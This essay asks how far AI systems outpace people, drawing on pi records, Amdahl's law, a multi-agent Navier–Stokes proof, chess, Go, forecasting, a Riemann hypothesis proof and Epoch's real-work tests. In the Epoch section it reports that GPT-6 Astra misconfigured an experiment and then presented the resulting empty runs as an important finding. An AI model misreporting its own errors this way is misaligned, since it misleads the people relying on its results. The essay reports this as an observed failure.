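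Independent checks can also take a lot of computing time. Most constants have no shortcut for checking like the one for pi. The record for the square root of 2, at 28 trillion digits, took 19.4 days to calculate and 19.0 days to check.

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean is more powerful than either remedy, because it works however unreliable the proof's author is. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of 1,000. Its answers are almost worthless unchecked, but with a checker it can make 5,000 attempts and have a 99% chance that at least one passes. The model then doesn't have to get every step right the first time, as a long chain of reasoning normally requires.

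Many kinds of work have a weaker equivalent of a proof checker. Programmers can run tests, and accountants can see whether the books balance. But a program can pass all its tests and still contain a bug, and there is no proof checker for business plans.

### People with the same tools

People can use calculators, programs and proof checkers too. If an AI system can be exact only by using ordinary software, it has little advantage over a person at a keyboard on tasks that people can turn into a program. Anyone with a laptop can now calculate more digits of pi than Shanks did, or list the moves for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, and an AI system would get exactly the same result.

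METR compares AI agents with people who generally get the same instructions and tools. It says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. Agents often write a program in one go, where a person would write it in stages, and they need to look up less.

AI models have the greatest advantage over people in tasks made up of many small judgements that nobody can turn into a program, such as finding the termination clause in each of 10,000 contracts. People make mistakes when they are tired, and few companies would pay three people to read every contract and compare their answers. A model can read each contract three times at little extra cost. At five seconds per vote, the three million votes in the Tower of Hanoi experiment would take one person more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

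Agreement among three people is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among three copies of a model. The people learned from different teachers and have different habits, so they are less likely to overlook the same error. Companies can get some of the same benefit by combining models from different developers, as long as those models didn't learn the same mistakes from the same text.

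## What greater speed and more copies can buy

Developers can run an AI system on faster chips and run as many copies as they have chips for. The payoff premise is that advantages like these make machines far better than people at most intellectual tasks. How much these advantages help depends on how fast a machine thinks, which is hard to tell from the speed of its chips, and on how much extra work it takes to get a better result.

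### From chip speed to thinking speed

In the Google DeepMind interview, Legg gave the figures behind his comparison of brains with data centres:

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about a million |
| Signal frequency | 100–200 per second | 10 billion per second | 50–100 million |
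| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

Power and weight measure size, and signal speed matters only in relation to distance, so none of these is a ratio of thinking speeds. Signals in a data centre have much further to go than signals in a brain. A nerve signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in about five milliseconds, while light crosses a 300-metre building in one microsecond. The light's crossing is 5,000 times faster, which is a big advantage but far less than the ten-million-fold difference in signal speed.

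Signal frequency is a misleading measure of thinking speed because a brain needs so few steps. People speak two or three words a second, so a neuron can fire only about 60 times per word. That is enough because the brain's 86 billion neurons work at the same time. Language models need far more steps. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run in which about 10,000 agents produced some 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 41 tokens a second for each agent. A chip running at two billion cycles a second completes almost 50 million cycles in the time an agent takes to write one token, although the chip may be serving many agents at once.

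A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so each agent wrote about 30 words a second on average, roughly 12 times as fast as a person speaks. This average includes time that agents spent waiting for programs to run. If some of the 10,000 agents joined late, each wrote faster than this.

People's output is slow by another measure too. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people work at about 10 bits a second in all of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain implants, explains that the figure counts only choices that change the outcome of the task, such as which key to press but not how hard to press it. English text carries about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. A typist working at 120 words a minute types ten characters a second,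 and so produces about 10 bits a second.

At four characters per token, an OpenAI agent produced about 160. But this measure leaves out any thinking that produces no output. A chess player who thinks for 20 minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves produces five bits. The figure still raises a difficulty for Deutsch's idea that people could keep up with machines by speeding up their own brains. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that the limit may be how fast a person can form the next decision. If so, a faster connection to a computer won't remove it.

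In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects "powerful AI" to run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Later in the essay, he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but then assumes only ten machine actions for each human one. All of these speeds are far below the ratios in Legg's comparison. A company would have to combine speed with copies to get a million times as much thinking as one person does. Ten thousand agents at 12 times human speed would do about 120,000 times as much, if writing speed is a fair measure of thinking.

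### Four kinds of problem

The table shows what a machine would gain on four kinds of problem by running a hundred times faster (the top of Amodei's first range) and a million times faster.

| Problem | 100 times the speed | A million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating pi, starting from a billion digits | about 58 times as many digits | about 250,000 times as many digits |
| Work that doubles with each extra variable | about 7 more variables | about 20 more variables |
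| A forecast whose errors keep doubling | about 7 more doubling times | about 20 more doubling times |
| Research that spends a tenth of its time on experiments | 9.2 times as fast | just under 10 times as fast |

Pi rewards speed well because, with the best algorithms, the work grows only a little faster than the number of digits.

Greater speed helps much less in the second row. Someone choosing which of n projects to fund has 2ⁿ possible combinations. If a computer can check every combination of 40 projects in an hour, a computer a million times faster can check every combination of 60 projects in about the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

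Forecasts of chaotic systems, such as the weather, have the same problem in another form. If an error starts at size e and doubles every T days, it grows to size E after

T × log₂(E/e) days

Making e a million times smaller would keep the forecast useful for about 20T days longer, or 40 days if errors doubled every two days. A faster machine would gain less than this, because faster thinking doesn't make a weather station's measurements a million times more precise. In real weather, very small errors also tend to grow faster than large ones.

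The last row follows from Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. If a fraction f of the time can't be shortened and the rest goes s times faster, the whole task goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If f is one tenth, research can never go more than ten times faster. A machine that is 100 times faster already makes research 9.2 times faster, so speeding the machine up by another factor of 10,000 raises the pace of research by less than a tenth. These figures illustrate Kelly's argument about colliders, but they also show that a tenfold gain is possible even when experiments can't be hurried at all.

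*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. By Amdahl's law, this requires that delays nobody can shorten make up less than a tenth of current research time, unless AI also reduces the number of experiments needed. The paper predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development.

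Extra copies usually help less than extra speed. A machine that is twice as fast finishes any calculation in half the time, but two copies do so only if they can divide up the work. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, the second copy has to wait. Copies are most useful when there are many separate things to try.

### Does complexity rule out superintelligence?

The writer Ramez Naam used problems like the one about funding projects to argue against a sudden rise to superintelligence. He pointed out that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take work proportional to the square of the molecule's size, and exact methods take far more.

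Naam suspected that designing minds is similar. Suppose designing a mind of intelligence x takes x² units of work. An AI of intelligence 2, twice that of the team that built it, and able to do two units of work, could then design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only about 70% of its own level. One of Naam's readers put several such rules into a spreadsheet, and progress leveled off under almost every rule in which difficulty grew faster than intelligence.

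The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes this argument at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and rejects it. Gwern points out that the 70% figure can't be literally right, because an AI could "design" a mind as intelligent as itself by copying its own files. Naam's calculation also holds computing power fixed, but an AI or its owners could buy more.

Gwern then breaks the broader case against powerful AI into steps and considers each one doubtful or false. The steps are that most tasks that need intelligence are computationally hard, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, that these bring slightly larger rewards, and that such rewards make little difference in the long run.

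One reason is that people rarely need a perfect answer. In the travelling-salesman problem, the number of possible routes grows extremely quickly as cities are added, but researchers have found the shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, which is close enough for delivery companies.

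Theorems about hard problems also usually concern the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. Programs that solve satisfiability problems are used every day in computer security, sometimes on problems with millions of variables. Engineers can often change the problem as well, for example by letting a warehouse robot that sees poorly follow barcodes on the floor.

Gwern's other main reply is that small advantages can have large consequences, especially in competition. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of about

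1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

If we ignore draws, Komodo would lose about one game in 17 to Carlsen, but only about one five-game match in 500, because Carlsen would have to win at least three of the five games. A slight edge in each move adds up to a large advantage over a game and an even larger one over a match.

A small lead can bring a large reward when companies compete for the same customers or armies fight each other. It brings less where the reward depends on the result itself. A drug that is 1% more effective than its rival may take the whole market, but it cures only 1% more patients. An AI system could therefore gain a great deal of money or power by being only slightly better than people at the task.

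Gwern also compares human brains with those of cats. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Increases with diminishing returns can therefore still have enormous consequences. The comparison doesn't show that another hundred-fold increase would matter as much, and human achievements also depend on language and on knowledge built up over generations.

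Naam's argument works better against an intelligence explosion than against the payoff premise, because machines that improve gradually can still end up far ahead of people. Gwern draws the modest conclusion that complexity theory shows neither people nor machines can do everything, but gives little indication of how far apart they can be.

### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026 OpenAI used thousands of copies of one model on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (blowup). In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each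 worth $1 million.

The official statement of the problem allows a blowup to involve an outside force if the force is smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent several years on this version, which few others were studying. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains their strategy. They start with a well-behaved flow and add a small correction that varies rapidly in space. They choose the correction to make the flow wilder while barely changing the force needed to produce that flow. Then they add a finer correction, and so on forever. The combined flow blows up, but for the most important equations they hadn't managed to keep the combined force smooth.

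Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used several AI models to take this strategy further. On 7 September they announced a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI announced its solution for Navier–Stokes about 12 hours later.

OpenAI says the effort began on 1 September, when its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite.

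Nearly 100 agents then found, in about 50 hours, a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also replaced the model with a further-trained version during the run, and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others.

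A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise and check the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of unbroken work. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to do as much. The true total is probably lower, because many agents joined partway through. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about three an hour for each agent, and wrote an average of 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they seem to have worked mostly on their own.

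### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster questioned how OpenAI had reached the same approach so quickly. He had been putting drafts of his work with Alpöge into Codex, and he says OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on them. He also says that Bubeck wanted to leave Alpöge, who works for a competitor, off a proposed paper, and asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster said he would go public. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. Buckmaster says he isn't accusing anyone and doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data.

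OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its announcement, the company said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. Live Science quotes Bubeck as denying that the company used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. OpenAI recognises that Alpöge and Buckmaster were the first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force.

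Even if OpenAI is right on every point, the agents had earlier work to build on. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof's strategy as closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI cites their papers, which were already public. The rumour may also have helped, since it gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on problems no one else had solved.

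### Copies and ideas

The run is good evidence that many copies can finish difficult work quickly once somebody has found a promising strategy. In his explanation, written before OpenAI's announcement, Tao already thought Alpöge and Buckmaster's method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. The agents reached that result within days. No university could have assembled 10,000 specialists in one narrow field at any price, because each takes many years to train. Copying contributed little to the calculation of pi, but here it gave OpenAI a workforce that people can't supply.

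The agents contributed ideas too. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, wrote a readable version of part of the proof. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), they call OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claim no original contribution. Their later paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), shortens the argument but still relies on "two ideas of OpenAI". The proof combines a swirling flow with rapid oscillations. The flow alone becomes infinitely fast but would need a badly behaved force, and the oscillations make the force smooth.

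It is harder to say how much of the success came from the number of copies. OpenAI changed the model, the number of agents and the prompts within a few days, and it hasn't published a comparison run with fewer agents or an older model. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth of the maximum for Navier–Stokes, which suggests that the new model mattered a lot. The agents also used about 170 billion tokens on the other problems they tried, but OpenAI announced no solutions to the other Millennium problems from that run.

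Some mathematicians doubt that the agents solved the most interesting version of the problem. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that most experts care about blowup without an outside force, and that OpenAI's proof needs a force unlike anything in nature. Within ten days of the announcement, three mathematicians proved that the proof's method cannot work without one. Running more agents on the same strategy, or running them for longer, would have brought them no closer to solving the version without a force.

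That version needed a different approach and was solved on 20 November. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales. They then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had expected one of a few routes to work, and this was among them. In both Navier–Stokes results, people had already identified the general strategy, and AI did much of the work of carrying it out.

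Mathematics also suits large numbers of copies unusually well. Unlike in drug research, agents can explore separate approaches without waiting for a laboratory, and a proof checker can reject any number of wrong answers.

Even in mathematics, part of the work still goes at human speed. The agents took 88 hours and the formal check took 17, but Lei and Ren's simplified proof of more than 110 pages didn't appear until November. Tao regards solving a problem as only a proxy for understanding it. If understanding is the goal, the slowest stage is now people reading the proof. Adding more agents to the search wouldn't shorten that stage, though agents that explained their proofs better might.

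## How far machines have moved past people, task by task

People have measured machines on many intellectual tasks, so the payoff premise can be compared with the results. For each task, it helps to ask when machines passed the best people, how large their lead is now, and whether a person's help still improves the result.

### Chess and Go

The Elo system rates chess players by their results, from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for Carlsen at his peak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that a program reached beginner level by 1957. Deep Blue famously beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match didn't prove that it was the stronger player. In 2006, a program's rating first exceeded the highest any person had reached.

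The margin was small at first and then grew. The last column of the table applies the rating formula to each pair of ratings.

| Year | Best program | Its rating | Highest human rating so far | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Rybka | 2902 | 2851 | 57% |
| 2016 | Komodo | 3358 | 2882 | 94% |
| 2020 | Top of the Swedish computer chess list | 3558 | 2882 | 98% |

The comparison with people is approximate because programs earn these ratings almost entirely by playing each other, and the figures come from different lists. Programs have improved since 2020, but people already lose nearly every game against them, so their results can't get much worse.

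For some years, teams of people and computers played the best chess. Kasparov had promoted such partnerships since 1998. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament that allowed any kind of help, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at deciding which positions the machines should examine more deeply. By 2025, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a human partner added almost nothing to the computer's play.

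In Go, machines overtook people later and faster. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. By October a new version could win 89 out of 100 games against the May version, a gain of about 360 rating points in five months. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore dates the point when machines passed the best people to 2017.

But a program that beats people by a large margin on average can still have blind spots, unlike a program for calculating pi. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs. Pelrine slowly surrounded a group of KataGo's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until too late. Another program had found this weakness by playing huge numbers of games against KataGo, but Pelrine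 exploited it without a computer's help.

### How long the crossing took

Alexander drew on Grace's evidence when he questioned whether machines would move quickly from an average person's level to Einstein's. Her research group, AI Impacts, has made estimates for several tasks.

| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Best people, 2006 | about 49 |
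| Draughts | Beginner, between about 1956 and 1961 | Best people, 1994 | over 33 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best people, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner, 1998 | Top professionals, about 2019 | about 21 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | about 10 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Machines took longest at games, perhaps because people have studied them so thoroughly. Thousands of players devote their lives to chess, so the gap in skill between a beginner and the world champion is very large. Hardly anyone practises labelling photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level for that task on five staff and friends, who missed the right label on 11% to 26% of pictures when given five guesses at each. Its trained person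 was a researcher who had learned many of the categories and had an error rate of 5.1%. A neural network reached 4.5% in 2015, but someone who had trained as hard as a chess master might have done better.

Grace also suggests why people vary so much when their brains have nearly the same design. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, calls this explanation "mutational load". If everyone carries some harmful mutations, a weak player may be like a machine with several faulty parts and a champion like one with very few, so their performance could differ greatly even if their design doesn't.

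Estimates like these are hard to make because researchers test some programs only against experts. This was one practical difficulty for *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to measure crossing times but ended up mostly comparing the strengths and weaknesses of people and programs.

Reaching expert level on a test also doesn't guarantee the same performance at work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis.

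In some games, such as draughts, there is a limit to how far a machine can get ahead of people. Grace notes that in 2007 researchers worked out how to play draughts perfectly from the opening position. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect program can't beat a person who makes no mistakes. Nobody knows where the limit is in chess.

### Hurricane forecasts

Unlike chess, weather forecasting needs up-to-date facts about the world. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to an AFP report, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). DeepMind trained its model on decades of weather records, including those of nearly 5,000 cyclones. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

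The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Up to 6 September, the model had predicted the storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well as the center had.

The experts who write the official forecasts can consult AI models, so this compares a machine with people who use machines. It resembles chess after teams of people and computers had stopped doing better than computers alone. But the comparison covers only part of one season, and the center's forecasters had to decide which models to trust before they knew which would do best, which is harder than picking the most accurate model afterwards.

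The margin is also much smaller than in chess, and it will probably stay smaller because the weather is chaotic. Even a small lead can matter, though, since an extra day's warning can save many lives. People still issue the warnings and decide when to tell a city to evacuate.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Mathematics requires few outside facts, and a computer can check the results. The research group Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that a program can mark. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the model solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer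 distinguish between the best models.

Models also improved at other kinds of work, but less evenly. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's combined scale for mathematics, but scored 164 on the scale for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

FrontierMath problems have known answers, but in October OpenAI released hundreds of results on previously open questions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706 significant ones, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives 377. Torres also cites a *Quanta* report that most came from a single prompt, so for those results a person contributed little beyond the question.

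Three years earlier, GPT-4 had often failed to multiply two three-digit numbers. Arithmetic without a calculator is a different skill from finding proofs, but this progress was still fast compared with chess, where programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous open problem fell on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any s greater than 1 is the endless sum

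ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly 1/2.

The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the standard formula overestimates that count by only about 3,100. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for ten billion is 100,000.

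Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros and found no exception, but checking more couldn't settle the question, because the next zero might always have been an exception. Somebody had to find an argument that covered all of them.

Alpöge published the argument as 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, with no accompanying paper. Volunteers then spent a day checking it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they confirmed:

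- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The method is similar to the rule for pi records, but stricter.

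### What Alpöge contributed

A person mattered much more in this proof than in OpenAI's October results. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had spent months working with Claude. He decided to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try combining them on the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

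One of Claude's suggestions particularly impressed him. The proof builds on a method that solves a simpler problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. That method depends on multiplicity, roughly how many times over a function is zero at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of transformations that would grow with the numbers, reaching about √X links for a sum with X terms.

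The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that AI could not have found the proof alone. He says that an exceptional mathematician guided the process, and that general intelligence would not have needed a guide. That fits Alpöge's account, but nobody has shown that a model given the same months and no guidance would have failed. Nor has anyone compared the joint result with what Claude or Alpöge could do alone. The proof does show that together they did something no mathematician had managed in 167 years.

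### Solving and understanding

Some mathematicians object to measuring progress by such results. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies damage mathematics when they use famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

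The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a machine can prove a theorem before people understand why it is true. A written version would take about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first said more than 250,000, but later called this a joke. Nobody has read the whole proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, so that each result eventually gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

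The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument isn't a proof unless people can share it and gain insight from it. On that definition, machines have no lead in proving theorems. But mathematicians had written hundreds of papers on what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and those conclusions are now established whether or not the AI's 17 million lines count as a proof.

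How far machines are ahead in mathematics therefore depends on what mathematics is for. AI systems, some with expert guidance, have now settled whether some statements are true when unaided mathematicians could not. There is much less evidence that they help people understand why those statements are true. The question of understanding never came up with pi, because nobody expected to learn anything from reading the digits.

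### Learning an unfamiliar game

Models can learn mathematics from centuries of written work, but ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, tries to measure how well a system copes with something new. It consists of game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

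In September OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which ARC Prize verified. Both results came from a setup that OpenAI had adapted for its own models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result, 79% (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, according to MindStudio, a software company. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so this is arguably a fairer test. But it makes comparisons with older models misleading, because OpenAI's chart showed those models' results on the standard setup. The difference of almost 30 points suggests that many of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on the standard setup came from losing track of its reasoning rather than from an inability to work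 out the rules.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 puts a machine level with people but can't show that it is far ahead, because people can already solve everything in the test. The progress from under 1% within eight months is still striking, because the test's designers chose tasks that were manageable for people but not for machines.

### Two predictions about people

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

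The Forecasting Research Institute gives people and language models the same questions about future events. In October 2025 it reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, though the date could be more than a year later. Even on that schedule, models would only now be matching individual superforecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also covers teams with simple tools. The prediction has held so far, but it will soon be seriously tested if models keep improving at the same rate.

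Both people and machines failed to predict how soon a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be announced. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, Williams reports, and Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was 2035 just before the announcement. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

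On the institute's scale, a forecast of probability p for something that happens scores (1 − p)², and the worst possible score is 1. The superforecasters' 10% scores 0.81 and Claude's 0.05% scores 0.999. The two forecasts were for different questions, and a single surprise is weak evidence of anybody's skill. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's main mistake was to overlook a non-mathematical clue, that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

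The prediction looks weaker for persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid people to take an online quiz, with a bonus for right answers. Each quiz-taker chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude succeeded more often in both directions. When it argued for wrong answers, the people it persuaded earned less.

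They did lose money, so the experiment meets part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to earlier tests. But they lost very little, and they lost it because they believed something false about a quiz question, not because anyone persuaded them to do something they knew would hurt them. The human persuaders also lacked the training that salespeople and negotiators have. The experiment shows that even a 2024 model could out-argue ordinary people on small matters, but not whether a current model could persuade a careful person to hand over their savings more often than a skilled fraudster could.

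### Epoch's own work

The commentator Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because it is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Epoch looked for the weak points by giving models jobs that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standards as for Epoch's employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

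The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements first. A person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes in every piece of work that fell short.

Some of the mistakes were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily. A designer at Epoch drew a clean, simple one.

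Newer models did no better at meeting the standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did perform at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

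That last weakness may help explain the others. A model that can't tell a good article from a mediocre one can't improve its work by writing a hundred drafts and keeping the best. This method works in mathematics because the program Lean can check which proofs are correct.

The test is harder for the models than it looks, because Hong and colleagues dropped chart-making from it after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail.

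Results are similar for freelance work, which covers a wider range of jobs. In the Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, human judges assess whether an AI agent's work on a real project is at least as good as a paid professional's. Early results were very poor, and a commenter on Epoch's post cited a success rate of 2.5% for the best agent on 240 projects. Newer models complete substantially more, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

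### What goes with a large margin

The table compares the tasks by the size of the machine's lead, how easily someone can check the result, and how much current information about the world the machine needs.

| Task | Lead over the best people | Checking a result | Outside facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating pi | Trillions of times as fast | Easy | None |
| Chess | About 98% of the points | Easy | None |
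| Go | Very large, with odd weaknesses | Easy | None |
| Proving theorems | Large, sometimes with expert guidance | Easy in Lean | Few |
| ARC-AGI-3 | None possible: people can solve it all | Easy | None |
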